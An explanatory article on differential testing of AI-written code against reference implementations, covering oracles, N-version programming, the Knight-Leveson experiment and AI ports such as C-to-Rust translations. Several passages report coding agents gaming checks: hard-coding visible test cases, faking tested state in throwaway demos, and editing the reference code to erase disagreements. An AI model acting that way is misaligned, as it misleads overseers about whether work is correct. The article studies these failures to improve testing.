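# Differential testing of AI-written code against independent reference implementations

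## What comparison with a second program can and cannot show

In differential testing, also called back-to-back testing, a tester runs two or more programs that implement the same requirement on the same inputs and examines every difference in their outputs. When the tester is checking AI-written code, that code is the *candidate*, and the program it is compared with is the *reference implementation*, or reference. The reference may be a program that people have trusted for years, or one that another programmer or model wrote separately from the same requirement. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes the method's use at Google, where engineers run two versions of a program on the same input because hand-written test cases no longer keep up with the size of the codebase.

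### Why a passing test suite is weak evidence

Most programmers check new code with a test suite, which is a list of inputs paired with the outputs they expect. A billing program, for example, might have a function that takes the date of one monthly payment and returns the date of the next. If a payment falls on the last day of a month, the next must fall on the last day of the following month. Otherwise, the next payment must fall on the same day of the following month, or on that month's last day if it has no such day. Almost any version of this function passes tests on 15 March, 10 June and 1 September, including versions that return wrong dates at the end of every month.

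Much AI-written code passes thin test suites of this sort. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) gathered 1,964 attempts by several language models at 41 recent problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Of these, 596 compiled and passed every public sample test, so the sample tests could not separate the correct programs among them from the incorrect ones. Tests that an agent writes for itself do little better. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents extended a codebase stage by stage, and only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests for the new feature. Where runs of the same task and stage differed in whether they passed their own tests, those that passed went on to pass the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those that failed. Some of the hidden failures are a matter of form (in 18.1% of them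 the hidden suite did not compile, often because the agent had chosen other names or types), but the five-point gap still makes an agent's own tests a weak predictor of the hidden result.

A programmer or a model can also fit code to the tests. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build other AI agents. Eleven of the runs that built one from scratch finished with at least 90 points on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on held-out cases. One of the eleven had hard-coded its two visible cases. In *Building to the Test* (2026), once agents had the tests to work against, they passed them by writing the tested state directly into a throwaway demonstration, while the library they were supposed to deliver stayed unused or missing.

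Tests can also reject correct programs, so a failed test does not prove that a program is wrong. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examines benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench, which gives coding agents real issues from open-source projects and grades their patches by running tests. These benchmarks accept some patches that behave differently from the developers' own fixes, and they reject some correct ones. For example, one patch stopped a date widget from crashing by returning the values the user had submitted, as the widget already did for other invalid dates, but it failed the test. When a language model loosened the tests that the paper's method had flagged as too strict, 61% of the patches that had failed only the evaluation tests passed. The figure was 29% when the model had to loosen tests for tasks that the method had not flagged.

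### The oracle problem and the pseudo-oracle

More tests would help, and a computer can produce a million payment dates in seconds, but it is hard to get the correct answer for each test. An *oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is correct: an expected value, a rule, a person or another program. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden's 1978 work and define the "oracle problem" as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from incorrect for a given input. Some oracles take no extra work to create, such as the rule that a crash is always wrong. But checking for crashes won't catch a payment date that is one day off, and Barr and colleagues observe that in most industrial testing a person has to check the output.

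Davis and Weyuker proposed a way round this in 1981. The hard case for them was a program written because nobody knows the answer, so no list of expected outputs can exist beforehand. They suggested using a *pseudo-oracle*, a second version of the program written, for example, independently by a different team or in an entirely different programming language. The tester runs both versions and accepts the result if they agree.

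For a candidate *c* and a reference *r*, the pseudo-oracle accepts input *x* when *c*(*x*) = *r*(*x*). Barr and colleagues call an oracle *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. A pseudo-oracle guarantees neither property. It rejects a correct candidate whenever the reference alone is wrong, which wastes some of the tester's time. It accepts a wrong candidate whenever the reference makes the same mistake, which is more serious because nothing prompts anyone to look for the error.

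### From voting to compilers

Around the same time, engineers building fault-tolerant systems were writing several programs for one requirement for a different purpose. *N-version programming*, proposed in 1978, means writing several versions of a program separately from one specification, running them together and taking the majority's output. Electropedia's *N-version programming* (2015) adds that the technique needs at least three versions, that the whole unit fails if there is no majority, and that its main users are in avionics and process control. The technique depends on *failure independence*, the assumption that when one version fails on an input, another is no more likely to fail on it. John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment gave strong evidence against that assumption.

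Several versions of one program are also useful for testing before the software goes into service. In back-to-back testing, the tester runs the variants on the same inputs, compares the outputs and analyses the errors behind any discrepancy, according to the definition that SER-RSE Bridge's *Back-to-back testing* takes from a standard guide to software engineering. The tester can stop to find out which version was wrong, while a voter in a running aircraft has to resolve a discrepancy at once and carry on.

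The second program can be a simulation rather than a full product. *An Effective Test Strategy*, a 1985 report from Xerox PARC, describes a test that generated random sequences of operations and compared the program's behaviour with that of a simulation of it. The best-known account of the method under its present name is McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998). His team at the computer maker DIGITAL, which worked on C compilers, generated random C programs, gave each one to several compilers, and kept those on which a compiler crashed, ran without end or produced a program with different output. McKeeman described this as using computer time in place of human effort. The method found new compiler bugs every day, but most were in the comparison compilers rather than DIGITAL's own, so the reference implementation cannot be assumed to be correct.

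### The procedure

Applied to AI-written code, the method has five steps.

1. Choose a reference, a second program for the same requirement, with some reason to expect that its errors lie in other places than the candidate's.
2. Generate inputs, usually by machine and in large numbers. They need no expected outputs.
3. Run both programs on each input under the same conditions and record what they return, including crashes and endless loops.
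4. Compare the outputs under a stated rule. For dates, plain equality will do. For floating-point numbers McKeeman had the test programs print only a few significant digits, because rounding differences did not interest his team. An input on which the outputs differ under the rule is a *disagreement*.
5. Adjudicate each disagreement by going back to the requirement and deciding whether the candidate, the reference, both or neither is wrong.

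The last step again needs an oracle, usually a person consulting the requirement. Differential testing therefore makes the oracle problem much smaller but does not eliminate it. If a million inputs produce twenty disagreements, someone has to work out the correct output for only those twenty inputs.

### Five outcomes for one input

Suppose there are two programs for the payment function, a candidate and a reference. The candidate looks up month lengths in a table where February always has 28 days. The reference adds one to the month and uses a date library to carry surplus days forward, so "31 February" becomes 3 March in a non-leap year. Neither program implements the rule about payments on the last day of a month, because both authors thought it repeated the rule about missing days.

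| Outcome | Payment date | Correct next date | Candidate | Reference | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 15 March 2027 | 15 April 2027 | 15 April 2027 | 15 April 2027 | Agreement |
| Only the candidate wrong | 29 January 2028 | 29 February 2028 | 28 February 2028 | 29 February 2028 | Disagreement |
| Only the reference wrong | 31 January 2027 | 28 February 2027 | 28 February 2027 | 3 March 2027 | Disagreement |
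| Both wrong, different outputs | 31 January 2028 | 29 February 2028 | 28 February 2028 | 2 March 2028 | Disagreement |
| Both wrong, same output | 30 April 2027 | 31 May 2027 | 30 May 2027 | 30 May 2027 | Agreement |

The two programs disagree for all three January dates, so in each case a tester learns that there is an error but may not resolve it correctly. For 31 January 2028, both programs are wrong, so an adjudicator who only chooses between their outputs will choose a wrong date. For 31 January 2027, the candidate is right, and a tester who defers to the reference would wrongly change the candidate to return 3 March. The programs would then agree, and comparing them would no longer reveal the error.

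For the payment of 30 April, the tester sees two equal dates, as for 15 March, and has no reason to check the requirement. The last two rows of the table are both *coincident failures*, inputs on which both implementations are wrong, but comparison misses only the *identical wrong output*. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which describes twenty programs built to one specification, calls such responses "identical-and-wrong". Only two of the faults common to several of those programs were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification, much as the payment function's does.

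A little arithmetic makes the limit exact. Assume that every input has one correct output. Among the inputs tested, let *d* be the share on which the programs disagree and *h* the share on which they give the same wrong output. Every input on which the candidate is wrong belongs to one group or the other, so the candidate's error rate is at most *d* + *h*. The tester can measure *d*. If *d* is zero, the candidate's error rate on those inputs is *h* itself, and running the two programs again will not reveal it. (Where a requirement permits several correct outputs the table needs a further row, for two right answers that differ. McKeeman met this often, since the C standard leaves compilers free to choose in many places.)

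The size of *h* depends a good deal on where the difficulty of the program lies. The compiler researcher John Regehr, whose group spent most of three years comparing C compilers on random programs and reported about 300 bugs, never saw two independent compilers produce the same wrong result. His explanation is that these bugs were deep in the optimizers, where each compiler works on its own internal representation and the wording of the C standard hardly matters. In experiments like Knight and Leveson's, he guessed, more of the complexity had to do directly with the specification, and people misread a specification in similar ways. When a reader of his post asked about errors that every compiler shares, Regehr conceded that his method would miss them, and that all he could do was add more compilers and assume that one of them was right. His record is still good evidence that two compilers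 rarely share an error, because a third that disagreed would have exposed the error. But it is poor evidence about the payment function, where nearly all the difficulty is in reading three rules correctly.

### What changes when a model writes the second program

For most of this history, the second program was expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* points out that *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. The technique was therefore used mostly by people who built safety-critical systems. Others could use comparison where a second implementation already existed, as it did for C. Language models have removed much of that cost, so a developer who has one AI-written payment function can ask for another, in a different language if needed.

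The second program may be less independent than it looks. When people wrote the programs, a different team and a different programming language were signs of separate work. If one model writes the function in both Python and Rust, the languages differ, but the same training lies behind both programs. Two models from different companies may also have learned from much of the same public code. If most of that code only replaces a day that the month lacks with the month's last day, both models' programs may well return 30 May. One reason for concern is that a 2026 repetition of Knight and Leveson's experiment, this time using coding agents, again found far more coincident failures than independence would predict, according to a summary on Shape of Code.

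Some researchers treat repeated samples from one model as separate attempts. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates many programs from one prompt, for instance by repeated random sampling or by rewording the prompt in 18 ways. The method runs all the programs on machine-generated inputs, sorts them into two groups by behaviour and returns the most central program of the larger group. The paper reports improvements on all four models tested, so agreement among samples is some evidence of correctness. But the method has no access to the right answer, so if most of the programs reflect the same misreading of the prompt, they will form the larger group and the returned program will contain that misreading.

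## Choosing the reference

A tester who wants a stronger check than a vote among one model's samples has to find a reference elsewhere. Six kinds of program can serve as the reference, and the choice determines what the tester can conclude when the AI-written code agrees with it.

| Reference | What agreement supports | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program being replaced | The candidate does what users already rely on | No second program to write, but old and new must run side by side | Its bugs become requirements |
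| A mature program of the same kind | The candidate behaves like software that many people have used | Often free, apart from matching formats and options | It has bugs of its own, and the AI may have learned from it or may call it |
| A short, slow version written for clarity | The candidate follows a reading of the requirement that a person can check line by line | Some hours or days of writing | Its author may misread the requirement, and it may be too slow for large inputs |
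| An executable formal model | The candidate matches a model with proven properties | Specialist work, much of it on proofs | The proofs may not cover the behaviour in question |
| A developer's accepted fix | The candidate resolves the issue as the maintainers did | Nothing, for past issues | A correct patch may behave differently |
| A second AI-written version | Two attempts gave the same answer | Very little | Both may contain the same error |

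A developer's fix exists only for a problem that somebody has already solved, so it is mainly useful for grading coding agents on past issues. A second AI-written version is the easiest reference to get, but it may fail on the same inputs as the code being tested, as different versions did in the 2026 repetition of Knight and Leveson's experiment.

### The program being replaced

When new code replaces old, the old program is the natural reference, since it already runs and its users depend on its output. The Ladybird browser project used its old C++ code this way in February 2026 to check an AI-assisted Rust port of part of LibJS, its JavaScript engine. The ported part reads a script, builds a tree of its structure and turns the tree into bytecode, a list of simple instructions for the engine to run. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) describes how he decided what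 to port and in what order, and steered two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with hundreds of small prompts. The work took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust.

From the start, Kling required the old and new code to produce byte-for-byte identical output. He compared the trees and the bytecode, and found no regressions on the 52,898 tests of test262, the conformance suite for JavaScript, or on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. He also browsed the web in a lockstep mode that ran both versions on every script a page loaded. Ladybird (2026) reported in its February newsletter that the Rust version was on by default on all platforms.

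Comparing bytecode is stricter than comparing what web pages do, because two compilers can keep a value in different registers and still run the script correctly. Kling prevented such harmless differences by having the Rust code copy the C++ version's register allocation, so every disagreement pointed to a mistake in the port. This makes adjudication easy, but it also makes the Rust read like translated C++, which he intends to simplify when the C++ version is retired. Agreement is strong evidence that the port matches the original, but no evidence that either follows the JavaScript standard. Test262 does check the standard, but "zero regressions" means only that the port broke nothing that had worked before. Kling ranks compatibility with the C++ code first and correctness "a close second".

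An old program in daily use also comes with realistic inputs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rebuilt the engine that decides whether a customer's policies permit a request, deriving the new code from a formal specification. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* reports that before deploying the new engine, AWS engineers checked that the specification matched the existing system's behaviour, eventually using 10<sup>15</sup> production samples.

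Running the old program's tests on the new code is a weaker check than comparing the two programs' outputs. Anthropic (2026) describes two of its own migrations. In the first, Claude ported Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, from Zig to Rust, producing a million lines in under two weeks. The port passed all of Bun's existing tests before the merge, but nineteen regressions surfaced afterwards. In the second, from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript, a developer ran seven real-world scenarios on both versions, then compared the output of every command with the Python original. Anthropic doesn't report how many faults later appeared in the TypeScript port, so the two cases do not measure how much comparison helped. But the nineteen regressions show that a test suite can be good enough to guide a million-line port and still leave some of the old behaviour unchecked.

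If a program uses random numbers, it and the reference need the same random seed for their outputs to be comparable. When the programmer vjeux had Claude port a Pokémon battle simulator of about 100,000 lines from JavaScript to Rust, he gave both versions the same seed for each battle, so that a correct port would reach the same state at every turn. He started with 100 battles and increased the number while Claude fixed hundreds of differences, about one every 20 minutes over three weeks. When he wrote up the project, 80 of the first 2.4 million battles still diverged.

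In his project, a script had pasted each original JavaScript method into the Rust files as a comment, to serve as the source of truth, and Claude sometimes changed that JavaScript to solve a problem. An agent that can edit the reference can remove a disagreement without fixing the candidate, so the tester should keep the reference and the comparison script where the agent cannot write to them.

### AI translations from C to Rust

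Researchers have studied this arrangement most closely in translation from C to Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors that C permits. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system. A language model translates a C function, and the system returns any compiler errors to the model for repair. Once the Rust compiles, the system reads the C function's parameters, return type and global variables, and generates a *harness*, a small program that calls both versions. A fuzzer, a tool that produces test inputs automatically, supplies raw bytes. The harness turns the bytes into inputs, runs both versions, converts their data types and compares the results. A crash in the Rust version counts against the translation only if the C version does not crash too. If the outputs differ,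 the model receives the failing input and tries again. If the time limit passes with no difference, the system accepts the translation.

The benchmark consisted of 50 C files, 30 of them from automotive software, and the models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4, all small or old by now. The first round of feedback raised the success rate by up to 24%, and feedback combined with repeated runs raised it by up to 50%. Success meant passing the same kind of fuzzing that guided the repairs. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove equivalence, but they consider it a strong indication for functions as small as theirs.

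Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, examined how reliable such acceptance is. He surveyed 34 translation systems and re-tested the eleven that had released both the original C and their own Rust in runnable form. He ran both programs on newly generated inputs, compared every output and traced each difference to its cause in the Rust. All eleven systems had released faulty translations. He found 160 defects in 126 translations, and 93 of the defects caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. One Rust function that should have computed hexagonal numbers, *n*(2*n* − 1), computed *n*<sup>2</sup> instead, so for *n* = 3 it returned 9 where the C returned 15.

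The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. Comparison with the original C could have exposed them, but for 81 of the 86, the released check never compared the programs on an input that would have done so. The hexagonal function was accepted by a system called VERT. One of VERT's two checks was a model checker, a tool that tries to prove a statement for every input within set bounds. For all 21 faulty translations it passed, its harness could never reach the line that compared the outputs. Other checks compared too little. One repaired the translated compressor's damaged output with a recovery tool before comparing it. Another looked only at the exit code of a test that printed its failure and then exited normally.

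Full comparison did better. Hassnain found six faulty files in the release of a system called FLOURINE, but FLOURINE's fuzzer had already rejected all six. The files were included because the release contained the first attempts at those functions instead of the accepted ones.

Hassnain's count is probably too low. When he planted bugs in translations, his own harnesses caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the system. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, since an AI assistant grouped the differences into defects and an author checked only a sample of twelve cases blind. Still, he confirmed every counted defect in the source code, and the exact total doesn't affect the main conclusion that a translator's success rate means little until someone has tested the check behind it. For migrations, Anthropic similarly advises running the comparison on deliberately broken code to make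 sure that it fails.

The original C is also not a valid reference for every input. The C standard leaves some operations undefined, such as a signed addition whose result is too large for its type, and a compiler may then do anything. Hassnain counted a difference only where the C passed tools that detect such operations and gave the same results under several compiler settings. For the remaining inputs, somebody has to know what the original developer intended. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives the example of an addition that might overflow. The developer may have known that the inputs would never be large enough, or may have inspected the compiled code and relied on the result wrapping round to zero. The source code looks the same in both cases, so neither a translator nor a comparison can determine which behaviour the port must keep.

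Proof is an alternative to sampling inputs. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) presents a tool that converts a C program and its Rust translation to the same low-level language and proves that the Rust *refines* the C, meaning roughly that the Rust does only what the C allows. AI agents write the part of the proof specific to each program, and a proof assistant checks it. In an evaluation on 519 C programs, validating a translation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. Such a proof covers inputs that a fuzzer would never try, but it still uses the C program as the reference, so it can't detect bugs that the Rust copies from the C.

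### Inherited bugs

Suppose a company's old billing program makes the 30 April mistake and returns 30 May. A port that corrects the date disagrees with the old program, while a port that repeats the mistake passes. Testing on more inputs will make the port match the old program more closely, including its errors.

In Hassnain's re-test, the original code of one C library was wrong and the Rust translation was right, but he counted the difference as a defect because the C was the oracle. In 12 of the 160 defects he counted, the Rust followed a bug fix or a recorded expected output instead of the C. Some of these came from a system that translated solutions to programming puzzles. For 7 of the 100 puzzles he tested, the C program did not reproduce the puzzle's expected outputs, so a translation could match the C or the expected outputs but not both.

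Keeping a bug is sometimes the right decision. Other software may depend on it, or customers may have arranged their accounts around the dates that the billing program actually produces. The behaviour of an old and widely used system can even replace the written rule. Regehr gives the example of the remainder in C when the smallest possible integer is divided by −1. As Regehr read it, the 1999 standard defined the result, but most compilers treated it as undefined, and the next standard made it undefined too.

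Keeping bugs temporarily also makes disagreements easier to diagnose. If a developer changes the language and corrects the behaviour in one step, any disagreement could be a translation error or an intended correction. Ladybird avoided this problem by matching the C++ code first and postponing improvements. It is best to fix bugs that cannot wait, such as security holes, in the old program before the port begins, so that the reference is correct on the affected inputs.

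If that is impractical, the developer can keep a list of intended differences. Each entry should identify the affected inputs as narrowly as possible and give the old and new outputs and the reason for the change. "Ignore differences at the end of the month" would be too broad for the payment function, because the test would also accept a port that returned 29 May. The new behaviour needs its own tests, because the developer can no longer check it against the old program.

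### A mature program of the same kind

A candidate that doesn't replace an existing program may still have well-established competitors. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a February 2026 Anthropic project in which 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler from scratch in Rust. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler is about 100,000 lines long and can build the Linux 6.9 kernel for three processor families.

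While the agents were working through test suites, each could take a different failing test. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single enormous test, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this with GCC, the long-established open-source compiler, which he treated as known to be good. The method works because different compilers can separately translate the many files of a C program before a linker joins the results.

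1. Compile a random selection of the kernel's files, amounting to most of them, with GCC. Compile the rest with Claude's compiler and link everything into one kernel.
2. Run the kernel. If it works, the fault is not in the files that Claude's compiler handled, and the agent can try another selection.
3. If the kernel fails, recompile some of those files with GCC and run it again. If it now works, the fault lies among the files that have just changed compiler. If it still fails, there is a fault among the files left with Claude's compiler.
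4. Repeat with the smaller group until the agent knows which file exposes the bug, and then fix the compiler.

Suppose Claude's compiler compiled 64 files and got one wrong. If each round halves the number of suspect files, it takes six rounds to find the bad one. Because the agents start from different random selections, they tend to find different bugs and can work in parallel again.

Halving fails when two files work separately with Claude's compiler but fail together. In a hypothetical example, Claude's compiler makes one file return a number with garbage in its unused bits and makes another file read those bits. GCC's code ignores those bits when reading a number and happens to leave them clean when returning one, so swapping either file to GCC makes the failure disappear. Carlini found such pairs with *delta debugging*, a technique that shrinks a failing set piece by piece. The tester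 moves a small group of files to GCC, keeps the change if the kernel still fails and undoes it if the kernel works. When no more files can move without the failure disappearing, those still compiled with Claude's compiler are the ones that fail together.

GCC supplied the good components, and the oracle was whether the kernel worked. The method could therefore locate any fault that stopped the kernel, but no others. After the release, a GitHub issue reported that the compiler still silently mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs from the generator Csmith and 5 of 101 from another, YARPGen. Regehr (2026), whose research group wrote both generators, then tested the compiler himself. He cut each failing program down to a few lines and had OpenAI's Codex repair the compiler, with GCC and LLVM as references. One bug could make the compiler treat the constant −8u as −8, although in C −8u is a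 large positive number (4,294,967,288 for a 32-bit type). After eleven fixes, about 200,000 programs from each generator produced no further mistranslations.

Regehr describes most of the eleven bugs as mistakes someone would make by implementing C without reading the standard closely. He does not think his group ever found a bug like these in GCC, where random testing mostly turns up errors in the optimizer. GCC was a good reference for this candidate because the two compilers tend to go wrong in different places, but it was still fallible. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) report testing by the same group in which every compiler sometimes generated wrong code from valid programs without any warning.

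Csmith and YARPGen produce only valid programs, so testing with them doesn't show how a compiler treats invalid ones. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports that Claude's compiler fails to detect many semantic errors. GCC could also serve as the reference for these errors if the tester supplies invalid programs and compares which ones each compiler rejects.

### A reference written for the purpose

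Most business code has no predecessor or famous competitor to use as a reference, so someone has to write one. The reference can leave out everything that makes production code complicated. For the payment function, it could list every date in the following month. If the day after the payment is the first of a month, it returns the last date on the list. Otherwise it returns the date with the same day number, or the last date if there is none. This is slower than using a table of month lengths, but a person can check it against the written rule in a minute, and there is no table that could contain the wrong length for February.

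A simple reference can be too slow for harder problems. For a delivery planner, it might try every order of stops and keep the shortest route. Ten stops have about 3.6 million orders, which a computer can try quickly. Twenty stops have more than 2 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so the reference could check only small cases and would miss a bug that appears only on long routes.

The reference needs tests too, because people will trust it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They judged 48 AI-written versions against a Python reference, which they had validated with 82 unit tests covering the known boundary conditions. If the reference had been wrong on some input, every correct version would have seemed to fail there, and these failures would have looked like a mistake that the versions shared.

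An executable formal model is a reference written in a language that also supports machine-checked proof. AWS uses one for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the engineers modelled Cedar's core in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and proved properties of the model, such as that a request is always denied if any rule forbids it. They wrote the production code separately in Rust, and every day they run both on millions of random combinations of rules, data and requests. By 2026 they were running about 100 million tests a night, according to *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026). The 2024 paper does not present Cedar's code as AI-written, but the method would work the same way if it were.

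The model has 1,673 lines, while the production code for the same components has 11,579, partly because of optimizations and helpful error messages. The proofs add another 5,714 lines to the model, so most of the work is in the proofs. During testing, the model's median time for an authorization decision was 6 microseconds, compared with 10 for the Rust code.

Comparing the Rust code with the model exposed ten bugs. Going by their descriptions, two were clearly faults in the Rust code and one was clearly a fault in the model, which rejected the valid IP address "::". Most of the other descriptions record only that the two programs differed. None of the seven properties that Disselkoen and colleagues list covers parsing IP addresses, so a model could satisfy all seven and still make that mistake. A model that people can read protects against this kind of error. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust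 cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* makes this an explicit aim, with Lean specifications that follow the published standard closely enough for cryptographers to review them.

One of the ten disagreements showed that the requirement was unclear. An early version of Cedar could report the size of a string, and the Lean and Rust programs measured size in different units. A flag emoji, for example, is one visible character, two Unicode code points and eight bytes in UTF-8. Both answers were defensible, but the engineers decided that the feature would confuse users and removed it. They might never have noticed the ambiguity if one program had been a translation of the other.

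The proofs and the random tests also found different bugs. Attempts at proof uncovered four bugs in Cedar's validator, which checks rules for type errors before use. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs, and random testing had missed it because such inputs are extremely rare. Cedar's parser has no Lean model, so the engineers could not test it by comparison with one. They tested it in other ways, for example by printing a rule, parsing the printed text and checking that the same rule came back.

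### Checking provenance

Before relying on agreement between the candidate and the reference, a tester should find out where the reference came from and what connects it to the candidate. Five questions cover most of this.

1. *Who wrote the reference, and from which document?* A reference written from the original requirement can reveal that the candidate's prompt left something out. A reference written from the same prompt cannot. If the authors asked for clarification, the tester should also record who received the answers.

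2. *Has the AI seen the reference?* In a port it has, by design, and comparison then checks only whether it copied correctly. In other cases the answer may be uncertain. Carlini's agents had no internet access, and he calls their compiler a clean-room implementation. But Regehr points out, in discussing Codex's repairs to it, that a model's training data contain many C compilers and that models are good at carrying ideas from one programming language to another. For any well-known open-source reference, it is safest to assume that the model has seen it. A private reference is better in this respect. Weiss and colleagues used unpublished automotive code partly because language models should not have met it in training.

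3. *Does the candidate copy or call the reference?* Claude's compiler could not produce small enough code for the 16-bit stage in which Linux starts on x86 processors, so it calls GCC for that stage. Comparing the two compilers there would compare GCC with itself. A tester can catch such calls by running the candidate on a machine from which the reference is missing. Copied code is harder to detect and calls for a search for long matching passages or the same odd constants.

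4. *Which libraries do both programs use?* A bug in a shared library produces the same wrong output on both sides. Cedar's Rust code relied on an outside package to parse internet addresses, and comparison with the Lean model exposed a bug in that package. If the model had called the same package, the two would have agreed. Several C++ compilers similarly share one commercial front end, the part that reads the source code, which Regehr identified as an opportunity for common failures even though the front end has a good reputation. For two payment functions, the first thing to check is whether both use the same date library.

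5. *Which exact versions did the tester compare?* In FLOURINE's release, 20 of the 286 files that Hassnain tested were ones that the system's own check had rejected. The comparison had worked, but its verdict belonged to different files. Storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the candidate and the reference with each test result makes such a mix-up easy to spot.

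## How often separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Checking provenance can reveal that a candidate and its reference share a library or a prompt, but not how often two programmers working independently will make mistakes on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson measured this in the 1980s, when engineers were already proposing to test safety-critical software by comparison. Knight and Leveson point out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that researchers in two earlier experiments had assumed two versions were correct wherever they agreed, so they could have missed errors common to both.

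### The Knight-Leveson experiment

The 27 programmers were students in graduate and senior undergraduate classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. They all wrote in Pascal from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. They sent their questions by email, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, the answer went to everyone.

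The task was a small anti-missile system, originally from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 radar points and decides whether each of fifteen conditions holds, for example whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the fifteen answers, using rules given in the input, to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students' programs also had to return their intermediate results, for a total of 241 yes/no values per input. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to the students. They also supplied a function for comparing real numbers at limited precision, so that rounding would not make correct programs look wrong.

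Each student received fifteen inputs with expected outputs for debugging. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Each program got a different set of 200, because a common test would have filtered the same mistakes out of every version.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared them with a 28th, the "gold" program, which had already been through several million test cases. A version failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 values differed from the gold program's. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, so if such events occur every ten minutes, a million inputs represent about twenty years of use.

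Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

To find out whether chance could explain this, suppose that version *i* fails on any input with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, whatever the other versions do. The probability that no version fails is then

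*P*<sub>0</sub> = (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p*<sub>27</sub>),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

*P*<sub>1</sub> = *P*<sub>0</sub> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *p*<sub>27</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>27</sub>)].

The probability that two or more programs fail on the same input is 1 − *P*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>, where *P*<sub>0</sub> is the probability that none fail and *P*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that exactly one fails. If the programs failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson observed, two or more would fail together on about 127 inputs in a million, a tenth of the actual number. In their test, the difference between the actual and expected numbers was 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

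An error in the gold program alone cannot explain the result, because it would have made every correct version seem to fail, and no more than eight versions failed on any input. Shared teaching at one university cannot explain it either, because versions from Virginia often failed on the same inputs as versions from Irvine.

### What the counts mean for two programs

A tester who compares a candidate with one reference needs to know how often two versions fail on the same input. An input on which *k* versions fail produces *k*(*k* − 1)/2 joint failures, one for each pair, so the published counts give 4,550 joint failures across the 351 possible pairs. On average, a pair failed together on 13 of the million inputs, compared with the 0.36 expected if failures were independent.

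For differential testing, though, 13 is small. The average version failed on 702 inputs, so another version also failed on less than 2% of them. Comparing the two outputs would have exposed the other 98%. One bad program accounts for just over half of all the failures and lowers the shared percentage, but without that program it is still at most about 4%. Comparison with a second program can therefore find most of the errors even when the statistical assumption of independence is badly wrong.

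Some pairs failed on the same inputs much more often than the average pair. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323. If version 8 had been the candidate and version 20 the reference, comparison might have exposed none of the candidate's failures. With the roles reversed, it would have exposed at least 613 of version 20's failures. A tester with a single reference does not know in advance how often it will fail on the same inputs as the candidate.

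### Why separate work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their authors never influence one another. Imagine everybody who might have written the program, and let *t*(*x*) be the proportion of them whose version fails on input *x*. (Eckhardt and Lee write θ for *t* and call it the intensity of coincident errors.) If a tester draws two versions separately from this population, the chance that both fail on one particular input is *t*(*x*)<sup>2</sup>. Averaged over all the inputs that the program will meet, the chance becomes

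E[*t*<sup>2</sup>] = E[*t*]<sup>2</sup> + Var(*t*).

The first term on the right is the value expected if programs failed independently. The variance measures how much *t* differs from input to input, and it is zero only if programs are equally likely to fail on every input. Eckhardt and Lee consider that unlikely in most applications.

They illustrate this with two coins, each of which lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4<sup>2</sup> + 0.5 × 0.6<sup>2</sup> = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if their results were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but if one lands tails, the condition is more likely to be the one that favours tails. Similarly, one program's failure is evidence that the input is difficult.

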